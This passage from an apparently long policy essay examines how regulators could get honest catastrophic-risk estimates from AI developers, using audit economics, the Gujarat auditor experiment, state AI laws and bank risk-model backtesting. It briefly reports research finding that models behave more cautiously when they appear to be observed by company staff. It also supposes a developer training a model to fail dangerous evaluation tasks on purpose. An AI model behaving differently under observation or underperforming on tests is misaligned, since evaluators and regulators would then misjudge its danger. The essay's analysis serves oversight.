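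Gan's regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival does not overtake. That leaves 30 months in all. In Gan's scenario, the final model without further safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a lab uses all its chips for safety research, each halving takes about three months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it were half as productive, the work would take over 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

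The lab must meet that minimum, but doing so is not enough because it also needs chips for development. Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least about 21 percent above the minimum. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its models along the same path it would have followed at full speed, but later. At that level of productivity, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan makes clear that all these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. They help show how a cap and a deadline interact, but they are not predictions.

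Even with the cap, the regulator still depends on the developer for honest information. The assessors need evidence precise enough to measure a monthly risk of 1 percent, but the evidence for one of Anthropic's ratings included a staff survey whose lowest option ran from 0 to 50 percent. Much of the evidence will also come from the developer. The regulator needs to know how productive safety research is too, and the developer knows more about this and has reasons to mislead. It might exaggerate the productivity of its safety work to get a lower risk assessment, or understate it to argue that the cap is incompatible with staying ahead of a rival.

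### Written estimates as evidence in court

A reporting requirement can reveal a developer's risk estimate only if the developer has written one down. Its lawyers may prefer that it didn't, because the estimate could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages (later reduced by the judge to $1.09bn) over a car whose fuel tank had caught fire in a crash. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which an engineer had calculated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per vehicle.

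In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether juries generally react this way by presenting accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it. Using a higher value for human life in the analysis did not help the company and could even hurt it, perhaps because jurors took the higher figure as a starting point for the award. These findings suggest that a company may be worse off in court if it has carefully considered a risk and kept a record than if it has never considered the risk at all.

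The participants read short summaries on their own rather than deliberating as a jury after a trial. They were also reacting to companies that had put a price on lives, which an AI developer does not do by merely writing down a risk of "10 percent". A plaintiff's lawyer would surely still point out that the developer knew the figure and released the model anyway. Even if juries would not react as the participants did, the fear that they might is enough to discourage developers from estimating risk or from recording any estimate they make.

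A legislature could remove the deterrent with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. American highway law has a similar rule. States survey their roads for dangerous spots to qualify for federal safety money, and they worried that accident victims would use the surveys against them. Congress barred using these surveys as evidence in damages suits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003).

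The AI laws offer developers much less protection. SB 53 exempts the quarterly summaries from public records requests but does not bar their use in a lawsuit. Under the preamble to the EU's safety chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not cover risk estimates. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, under one of the laws California passed in September 2026, an independent audit can help a developer limit its liability.

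A safe harbour for written estimates would need limits. If nobody could use an internal estimate against the developer, the attorney general would lose the best evidence that a published estimate was false. A legislature could instead bar accident victims, but not the state, from using internal estimates. That would make negligence harder for victims to prove and so weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. The difficulty arises only where damages depend on what the company knew. Under a fixed charge for any accident, like the $20bn in the running example, a developer owes the same whether its files contain an estimate of 1 percent, 10 percent or none at all, so it has no reason to avoid recording one.

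## Audits and penalties for false reports

California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require audits to detect them. An auditor could read the developer's files, question its staff and rerun some of its tests, and the state could punish any false report that was discovered. It is simple to calculate how often audits must happen and how large the penalty must be to deter false reports, but harder to find an auditor who can recognise a false risk estimate and will report it.

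### When lying stops paying

Suppose the regulator again approves any model with a reported risk below 5 percent, but now audits some of the reports. Let *a* be the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit exposes a false report, *V* the developer's gain from a false low report and *L* the penalty. A developer that the auditor catches also loses the release. A high type that tells the truth gets nothing, because the regulator refuses its model. If it lies, it expects

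(1 − *ad*)*V* − *adL*,

so lying does not pay if

*ad*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*.

In the running example *V* is $1bn. If audits expose half of all false reports and the penalty is $2bn, the regulator must audit at least two thirds of reports. The required rate changes quickly with the penalty:

| Penalty | Audits expose half of lies | Audits expose every lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1m | No rate is enough | 99.9% |
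| $1bn | 100% | 50% |
| $2bn | 67% | 33% |
| $8bn | 22% | 11% |

The first row uses the maximum penalty under SB 53. The little deterrence in that row comes almost entirely from the threat of losing the release, which SB 53 does not impose. Without that threat, the condition becomes *adL* ≥ *V*. A $2bn penalty then works only if the regulator audits everyone, and a $1m penalty deters only lies worth less than $0.5m to the developer.

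Late audits have a similar effect. With a $2bn penalty, the regulator has to audit 80 percent of reports if the developer has already earned half its $1bn by the time the auditor catches it. Developers replace their models every few months, so an annual audit may well come after the developer has earned most of the money.

Faking a report can also take more effort than writing an honest one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive nearly the same condition for a pair of AI agents, one proposing trades and the other checking them, but also account for the effort of producing each report. On their payoffs, any extra effort a false report requires makes lying less attractive (their published inequality has the sign of this term reversed). For an AI company, getting dozens of employees to keep quiet would be harder than doctoring documents.

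An auditor may also accuse an honest developer. Suppose the regulator audits everyone and the penalty is $2bn. A low-risk developer that truthfully reports 1 percent will stay out of the market if the chance of a false accusation is above one third. One third is also the lowest detection rate that deters a high-risk developer from lying. Raising the penalty to $8bn lowers both thresholds to 11 percent. So a heavy penalty can make up for an auditor who misses most lies, but only if that auditor very rarely accuses honest developers.

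### Which reports to audit

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) is the starting point for the economics of costly audits. An investor finances a project whose returns only the entrepreneur can see, unless the investor pays to verify them. In the textbook version of the solution, the entrepreneur owes a fixed sum. If he pays it, the investor doesn't check the returns. If he says he can't, the investor verifies the returns and takes whatever there is. This is ordinary debt with bankruptcy, and it works because claiming to be unable to pay triggers an audit. The investor saves money by verifying only the claims that would benefit the entrepreneur.

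An AI regulator can spend its whole audit budget on reports of 1 percent risk, because no developer gains by falsely reporting a risk of 10 percent.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how to divide audits among many kinds of claim. In one example, applicants to an American benefit programme must own less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces an audit rate for each possible claim, and each applicant then makes the claim with the best expected payoff. The agency's best policy makes the expected payoffs from different false claims roughly equal, so more valuable claims usually need more auditing. Suppose an AI regulator offered a full release worth $1bn and a restricted release worth $0.4bn. With a $2bn penalty and audits that expose half of the lies they examine, it would need to audit two thirds of claims for full release but only one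 third of claims for restricted release to make lying unprofitable.

Das and colleagues also assume that when several outcomes are possible, applicants settle on the worst one for the agency. In one of their examples, an audit rate of exactly 25 percent leaves liars and honest applicants equally well off. Everyone might then lie, so the agency's payoff could be as low as 0.25. At a rate slightly above 25 percent, nobody lies and the agency's payoff is nearly 1.875. A regulator that calculates a minimum audit rate of two thirds should therefore audit at a slightly higher rate.

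A limited budget creates a worse problem, because the audit rate falls as more developers lie. Suppose there are many developers, 60 percent of them low types, and the regulator can afford to audit half of them. If everyone is honest, only the low types report a risk of 1 percent, so the regulator can audit 83 percent of those reports, and a high type would lose by lying. If all the high types lie, every developer reports 1 percent, the audit rate falls to 50 percent, and the high types gain by lying. Either situation can persist, and Das and colleagues would have the regulator plan for the second.

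The model fits a frontier developer in some respects. The developer has private information and responds to incentives, and a legislature can commit the regulator to a policy by writing it into law. Commitment is necessary because once audits have led everyone to report honestly, further audits cost money and find nothing, so the regulator would be tempted to stop them.

Other assumptions fit badly. The model has so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. This makes the regulator's job easier, since it can audit all of them. In the running example, the information is worth $0.40bn per developer, far more than any plausible audit would cost. The model also assumes that a liar who knows an audit is coming would rather tell the truth. With a penalty of $1m and an even chance of detection, a high type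 with $1bn at stake would lie anyway. The model also assumes that audits always uncover the truth. Once a regulator audits everyone, the only parts of the formula still in doubt are the detection rate and the size of the penalty.

### A lottery in place of an inspection

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives an example in which an audit company gets the truth from a bank without inspecting anything. The company scores the bank from 0 to 1 and wants to give high scores only to banks with high standards. Every bank wants a high score, but banks are averse to risk. They value a score at its square root, so they value a certain 0.25 as much as an even chance of 1 or 0.

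Suppose 40 percent of banks have high standards. Under the best policy, a bank that claims high standards has a one-in-three chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, while a bank that admits to low standards gets 1/9 for certain. Both offers are worth 1/3 to any bank, so no bank gains by lying. The lottery does the company little harm when the bank has high standards, because the company cares only about the average score, and the certain low score suits the company when the bank has low standards. The company's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

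The same device would help the AI regulator somewhat. A regulator that can only approve or refuse a release cannot get the public more than $0.08bn by asking questions. Suppose it can also approve a smaller release, with profit and harm reduced in proportion, and the developer is as risk-averse as Iakovlev's bank. A developer that reports a 1 percent risk gets a 60 percent chance of full release and otherwise nothing, while one that reports 10 percent is certain to get a release at 36 percent of full scale. Each developer values the two offers equally, and the public gets about $0.14bn, well short of the $0.48bn available to a regulator that knows the developer's type.

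How well the scheme works depends heavily on the developer's attitude to risk. A company whose shareholders also own many other companies may care only about average profit, and then the lottery gains the regulator nothing. The scheme would also be hard to defend in public, because the regulator would reject 40 percent of the models it believed to be safe and allow some release of every model it believed to be dangerous.

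Iakovlev worries that indifference is a weak reason to be honest. A bank that does equally well whatever it reports could send meaningless reports, and a company bound to follow its rule would have to act on them. He therefore proposes that the company follow the rule only some of the time and otherwise use its own judgement. In his simplest case, with two equally likely types of bank, the only informative equilibrium has good banks reporting low standards and bad banks reporting high ones. These reports completely reveal each bank's type, so the company scores banks correctly whenever it is free to judge. However, he has to assume that banks don't all send the same report, which a small group of AI companies with similar legal advice might do.

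### What an auditor of an estimate can check

An auditor can't check a risk estimate the way a benefits office checks an applicant's bank balance, because no instrument can show that a model had a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. Learning the risk from experience is also slow. If a developer released ten such models and reported 1 percent for each, there would still be a 35 percent chance of no accident. So the auditor has to find out what the developer believed when it reported.

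Internal forecasts, in risk assessments, board papers or messages between employees, are the most direct evidence of a developer's own estimate of risk. But a developer that expects auditors or plaintiffs' lawyers to read its forecasts has a reason to stop writing them down, or to write them with those readers in mind. Requiring staff to record dated forecasts before each release would help, particularly if several people had to make them separately, because those people would then have to cooperate to produce a false set.

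Test logs show which tests the developer ran, how much effort it put into them and which results it left out of its report. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, which uncovered the missing answer, is a small example of such a check. Logs can also reveal unintentional errors, such as Anthropic's idle filters.

Interviews may matter more than documents. At NASA, an auditor who read only management's reports would have missed the engineers' far higher risk estimate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Scientific American, 2026) that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

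Auditors can also compare the estimate with the developer's decisions. A developer that reports a 1 percent risk but keeps the model off its own network, or tells its investors to expect large claims, seems to believe the risk is higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because a cautious developer may take expensive precautions against a small risk. Auditors also can't learn anything from the decision to release in the running example, because both types of developer want to release.

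A model may behave differently when an auditor reruns tests on it than it does for ordinary users. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. An auditor working inside the company might therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public does.

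All these checks are better at exposing lies than at correcting sincere mistakes. If a developer believes the risk is 1 percent and the auditor thinks the evidence supports 10 percent, the auditor can say so, but the disagreement does not show that the developer reported falsely.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required some industrial plants to choose and pay a private firm to audit their emissions every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

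The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the plants under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

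Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that regulators might also look for in AI risk estimates. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules and were more truthful under the new ones, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

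The old auditors reported at most about 12 percent of the violations they were sent to find. If an AI regulator's auditors did no better, a $2bn penalty would not deter false reports even if every report were audited, and the penalty would have to be about $7.4bn.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the money or the rechecks. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the risk of an AI model. If a second engineer gets a very different reading from the same chimney, the first reading is suspect, but two competent AI auditors could read the same files and honestly disagree about whether the risk is 1 or 10 percent. Rechecks would therefore be weaker in AI, except for facts such as whether the developer left out a test. That room for disagreement would make it easier for a lenient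 auditor to excuse a generous reading of the evidence, so the conflict of interest may do more damage in AI than it did in Gujarat.

### Who chooses the auditor of an AI company

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire a competent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

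Under SB 315, the auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff. The auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

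The audit covers compliance with a section of the act that, among other things, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether the developer believed what it published. But most of the section concerns whether the developer has written and followed a safety framework, which it could do while privately putting the risk at 10 percent. The penalty for a false statement is at most $1m, or $3m for later violations, and nothing in the act takes the model off the market. Like California's law, the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

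California chose a voluntary system. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one. A designated organisation may charge the developer a market rate that doesn't depend on the result, and must stay free of the developer's control. It has no legal right of access, so it sees only what the developer agrees to show it. It reports to the state every year on its own methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it finds at a developer. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

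A developer might still want such an audit because the law makes it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if somebody sues over harm from the model.

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 between the government and leading AI companies. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promises to set up robust internal controls, give an internal team the power to run them and have an external auditor evaluate both. A committee of independent directors then reviews the auditor's reports. The company picks the auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promise, but the Cato Institute points out that the accord doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust" or what the sanctions would be.

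Anthropic has offered outside evaluators the most access. In an essay of 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. According to Krywko, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

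| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who receives the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Emissions | Regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably needed to judge compliance | Developer, then the state and the public with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | Whatever the developer agrees to | No rule |
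| White House Accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Internal controls and the team running them | Committee of the developer's board |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Roughly what the company's risk teams see | The public, with redactions |

None of the AI schemes copies the Gujarat reforms. Illinois and California forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer in either state can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, as Gujarat's plants could before the reforms.

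### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of these schemes argue that the government doesn't know enough to do the job itself. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) summarizes their reasoning before criticizing it. Supporters think that private verifiers work closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition between verifiers should improve their standards and keep them current as models change. The Cato Institute adds that letting a company pick an unlicensed auditor avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

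Letting developers choose their auditors may also get the auditors better access. A developer has to show its auditor material that could help a rival or a weapon builder, and it will probably show more to people it trusts. Anthropic, for instance, let METR read the redacted passages of its risk report, though no law required it to. Assigning auditors at random would also sometimes send an unsuitable one, because there may be few organisations able to assemble a full audit team. Chiodo told Krywko that such a team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because a role with no counterpart can't be audited.

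Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that a developer who can choose its verifier will choose the most lenient one. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers paid these agencies to rate their securities, and competition made the agencies more lenient because strict ones lost business to lax ones. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but to recognise leniency it would need the expertise that it lacks, which is why the schemes use private verifiers.

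Defenders of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that people who buy a toaster want strict tests because they are the ones it might burn, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer. He would replace paid verifiers with insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk.

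Chiodo expects embedded evaluators to make friends with the staff, go for drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise the company afterwards. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in the same article, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". She also doubts that redactions will stay limited to technical details, because someone at the company has to decide what counts as proprietary. But evaluators who work closely with staff can also talk to them, which SB 315 does not guarantee, and a rule that moved evaluators to another company every year or two would limit the friendships.

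Gujarat's results support Weil's position on who should choose and pay auditors, but they don't show that insurers should do it. Reputation might matter more to AI auditors than it did to Gujarat's auditing firms, because METR and its peers would be of little use to anyone if the public stopped believing them. But the rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and a new firm seeking its first large client doesn't yet have one.

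A state could keep much of the benefit of private expertise without letting developers choose their own auditors. It could let each developer reject an auditor over a real conflict or security concern, then assign one of the remaining qualified firms at random. Illinois's SB 315 already makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of administering the act, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge. Rechecks would be cheap because the industry is so small. If ten companies came under the act, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean two a year.

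## Banks that report their own risk estimates to regulators

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have let banks use their own models to estimate how much they might lose on trading. Supervisors can compare these estimates with a new outcome every trading day, while an auditor of an AI developer has almost no outcomes to compare with a risk estimate. A bank has to fund part of its trading with shareholders' money, or *capital*, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. Riskier trading requires more capital, which is expensive, so the bank gains by understating its risk.

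### Counting the bad days

*Value at risk* is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, here 1 percent. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how to check this figure. (The Committee writes international standards for bank supervision, which national authorities then adopt.)

Each day, the bank's model produces a value at risk for the next day. If the bank then loses more than that, the day counts as an *exception*. Every quarter, the supervisor checks the number of exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three. The bank's capital requirement is its value at risk over ten days times a multiplier, which rises with the number of exceptions.

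| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current | Probability if losses exceed the figure on 1% of days | Probability if they exceed it on 3% of days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 7% | 11% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1% | 15% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | under 1% | 14% |
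| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | under 1% | 12% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | under 1% | 22% |

No single cut-off would work well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11 percent of accurate models and still accept 44 percent of models for which losses exceed the estimate on 2 percent of days. The 1996 rules therefore let a bank in the yellow zone argue that it was unlucky, though it must prove this. In the red zone, the increase in the multiplier is almost automatic. Banks still plead bad luck, as when bankers blamed market volatility caused by tariffs for the rise in JP Morgan's multiplier, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*.

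The penalty for understating risk is mild. Suppose trading results follow a bell curve and an honest bank reports a ten-day value at risk of $100m, so it needs $300m of capital. A bank with the same trades that reports $81m will have losses above its reported figure on about 3 percent of days, but initially needs only $243m. After a year of results, its expected multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.64, so it needs $295m. The honest bank needs $305m on average, because it also has some unlucky years. The Basel Committee chose the multiplier increases to bring an inaccurate model back up to the 1 percent standard, so a bank caught understating its risk has to hold roughly as much capital as if it had reported honestly. Any real deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as the supervisor's power to stop the bank from using its model.

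The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, bases capital on the average loss on the worst days instead of value at risk, but supervisors still count exceptions to value at risk. The standard also requires a separate test for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use the regulator's standard formula instead of the bank's model. Any day for which the bank can't produce a figure counts as an exception.

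### A maximum loss of the bank's own choosing

The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a different scheme, the *pre-commitment approach*. The bank states the most it will lose on its trading over a set period, such as the next quarter, and that amount becomes its capital requirement. If it loses more, it pays a penalty. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) models the penalty as a fine for each dollar of loss above the commitment.

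In a simplified version, let *C* be the commitment, *c* the cost of holding a dollar of capital for the quarter and *f* the fine per dollar of excess loss. Committing one more dollar costs the bank *c* and saves it *f* if its losses exceed *C*. The bank therefore raises *C* until

*f* × Pr(loss > *C*) = *c*.

If capital costs 2 cents per dollar and the fine is $2 for each dollar of loss above the bank's commitment, the bank commits the amount it believes its losses have a 1 percent chance of exceeding. This arrangement is in effect a proper scoring rule for a loss instead of a probability. The commitment also reflects what managers know that isn't in the bank's model, such as how quickly they could sell if prices fell.

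But the regulator has to know *c* to set *f*. If capital costs another bank 6 cents, the same $2 fine leads it to choose a loss with a 3 percent chance of being exceeded. Parkinson (1998), a Federal Reserve official, wrote in *Commentary* that the right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators can't observe. Kupiec and O'Brien found the same problem when they simulated three banks with different lending opportunities. One did not gamble on its trading even without a fine. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss stopped another from gambling, but the third stopped only at $2.

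A fine also does little to deter a bank that expects to fail before it has to pay. Kupiec and O'Brien show that if a bank has no profitable loans to make and can raise capital and take risks without limit, it will either avoid all risk of default or bet everything, whatever the fine. Limited liability weakens the fine, just as it undermines accident charges for a thinly funded AI developer.

The scheme also assumes that the people who choose the trades care about the fine. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, object that shareholders pay the fine while managers take the risks, sometimes in the hope of becoming stars. They suggest returning a bank that breaks its commitment to fixed capital rules for a time, to limit the risks its managers could take. Parkinson liked the proposal but doubted that fixed rules control managers any better. Barings, a British bank,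 collapsed because of positions hidden from its senior management, and no value-at-risk calculation would have included them.

Ten large banks tried pre-commitment from October 1996 to September 1997. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) reports that none lost more than it had committed and that the banks concluded the approach was viable. But Parkinson pointed out that none of them had lost money in any quarter, so a bank that committed nothing would have passed too. The banks had generally committed much less capital than the Basel rules would have required, and they wanted public disclosure to be the only penalty for a breach. By October 1998, the Basel Committee was not actively considering pre-commitment, and most regulators seemed to expect checking banks' own models to work well.

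### What banks reported when capital was short

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether it did, using 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period. The average was 0.09 in the calm years up to 2006, when the banks if anything overstated their risk, but it rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

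Banks reported their risk less accurately when they were short of capital. If a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions the following quarter, over twice the average. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and shocks that hit all of them at once. Reported risk also responded less to recent market volatility when capital was low, which may be how the banks kept their figures down.

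Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones to test a possible innocent explanation, that the banks with the worst models lost the most capital in the financial crisis and then kept having exceptions. A green bank has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a yellow bank has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A bank with five exceptions probably has a slightly worse model than one with four, and bad quarters tend to come in runs, but these effects are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

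Several banks often share one loan, which allows another test of their estimates because each bank estimates the chance that the same borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 large banks from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same borrowers. The gap between low- and high-capital banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. Their published article, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (2018), reports the same pattern.

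Sincere optimism alone probably doesn't explain why banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual attitude to risk, and it was stronger for borrowers about whom outsiders knew little. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, so the banks may have relied on other information when their own money was at stake.

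*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks. According to Plosser and Santos's summary of an early version, banks reported lower chances of default for loans whose capital charge depended on the banks' own models than for loans under the standard formula. Yet the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often. The early version used firms that had loans of both kinds, so differences between borrowers are unlikely to explain the result.

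A bank, like an AI developer, can lower its reported risk without breaking any rule. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) examined modelling choices, such as how many years of past prices to use, and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

Some of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates is not strategic. Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) found that nine large American banks gave widely differing estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Letting banks use their own models may also have helped outsiders assess the banks. Bruno, Marino and Nocera's *Internal Ratings and Bank Opacity* (2021) found that analysts predicted European banks' earnings more accurately when the banks made more use of their own models, apparently because the rules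 required them to disclose more about their loans. This benefit faded at banks with little capital.

If AI developers behave like banks, their risk estimates will be least reliable when the developers are short of money or behind a rival. An audit just before a funding round may therefore be more useful than one on a fixed date.

### Five years without an accident

Banks understated their risk even though supervisors could check their trading figures against about 250 results a year. An AI regulator that waits for accidents has one result a year per developer. If the 1 and 10 percent in the running example are annual probabilities, a low type has a 95 percent chance of going five years without an accident, and a high type has a 59 percent chance. A regulator that was initially 60 percent confident that a developer was a low type would be only 71 percent confident after five years without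 an accident, and would need 27 such years to reach 95 percent. By then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

With daily results, the same difference would be obvious within a year. A bank whose losses exceeded its figure on 10 percent of days would have about 25 exceptions and almost no chance of staying in the green zone.

The AI regulator would learn more from an accident. If one happened in the first year, the chance that the developer is the low type would fall from 60 to 13 percent, but the accident would cost the public $20bn.

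### Scoring smaller events

The regulator could instead score developers' estimates of more frequent events. Bank supervisors already do this. They worry about losses that could make a bank fail, but they check the bank's estimates by counting smaller losses that should happen two or three times a year. Parkinson warned that a bank could pass this test and still suffer severe losses from more extreme price movements.

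Suppose there are on average 50 near misses for every AI accident, where a near miss means a safeguard fails but nobody suffers serious harm. A low-risk developer averages half a near miss a year and a high-risk developer averages five. The chance of a year without a near miss is 61 percent for the low-risk developer and less than 1 percent for the high-risk one, so a regulator can learn more from one year of near-miss records than from decades without accidents.

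This works only if the ratio of near misses to accidents is the same for both types. A high type could fix the faults that cause most near misses and leave the more serious ones. With only five near misses per accident, it would expect half a near miss a year, the same as the low type, and would get a better score for fixing the wrong faults. It could also stop looking for near misses. Anthropic, for example, discovered its model's unintended internet access only when it reviewed old records. Counting missing data as a failure, as the Basel rules do, helps only if the regulator knows the data should exist.

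Developers would find it harder to avoid forecasting test results. Before an independent assessor gives a new model 200 tasks, the developer could state how likely the model is to succeed at each, and the regulator could score those forecasts. The tests would provide almost as many outcomes as a bank gets from a year of daily trading, whether or not the regulator later allowed the release.

But a developer has more control over its model than a bank has over the market. It could train the model to fail dangerous tasks in the test, predict those failures correctly and look both safe and honest. Banks could manipulate their results to a lesser extent, because fee income can offset trading losses and hide exceptions. The Basel Committee warned of this in 1996, and its current rules exclude fees from the results that supervisors count. To prevent similar manipulation, an AI regulator would have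 to let the assessor choose the tasks, the version of the model and how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed.

Even honest forecasts of test results would not reveal a developer's private estimate of risk. A developer could predict all 200 results well and still report a 1 percent chance of an accident while believing the chance was 10 percent. The regulator would need its own formula for turning test results into a probability of harm, much as the Basel rules used a multiplier of three to turn daily losses into capital requirements. Parkinson called the multiplier arbitrary and thought it might encourage banks to trade assets for which it was too low, such as emerging-market currencies. A developer could likewise take more risk in areas with no scored tests. If the regulator scored each kind of danger separately, as bank supervisors do with trading desks, good forecasts about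 hacking could not make up for bad ones about biological weapons, but dangers without tests would still go unscored.

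## Menus of offers that let a developer's choice reveal its estimate

A regulator can offer developers several sets of terms and infer each developer's estimate of risk from the set it picks. Economists call this *screening*, and the list of terms a *menu*. Car insurers screen drivers by offering a cheap policy with a large excess and a more expensive one with a small excess, because drivers who expect few accidents tend to take the cheap policy. Banks under pre-commitment also chose from a menu, since each could pick any capital requirement if it accepted the fine that came with it.

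Screening is most useful where nobody can verify a statement. A risk estimate is a forecast, and forecasts are hard to audit. Ofgem (2018), the regulator of Britain's gas and electricity networks, concluded that auditors could help ensure that companies report past data accurately, but would be far less effective at holding managers to account for their forecasts.

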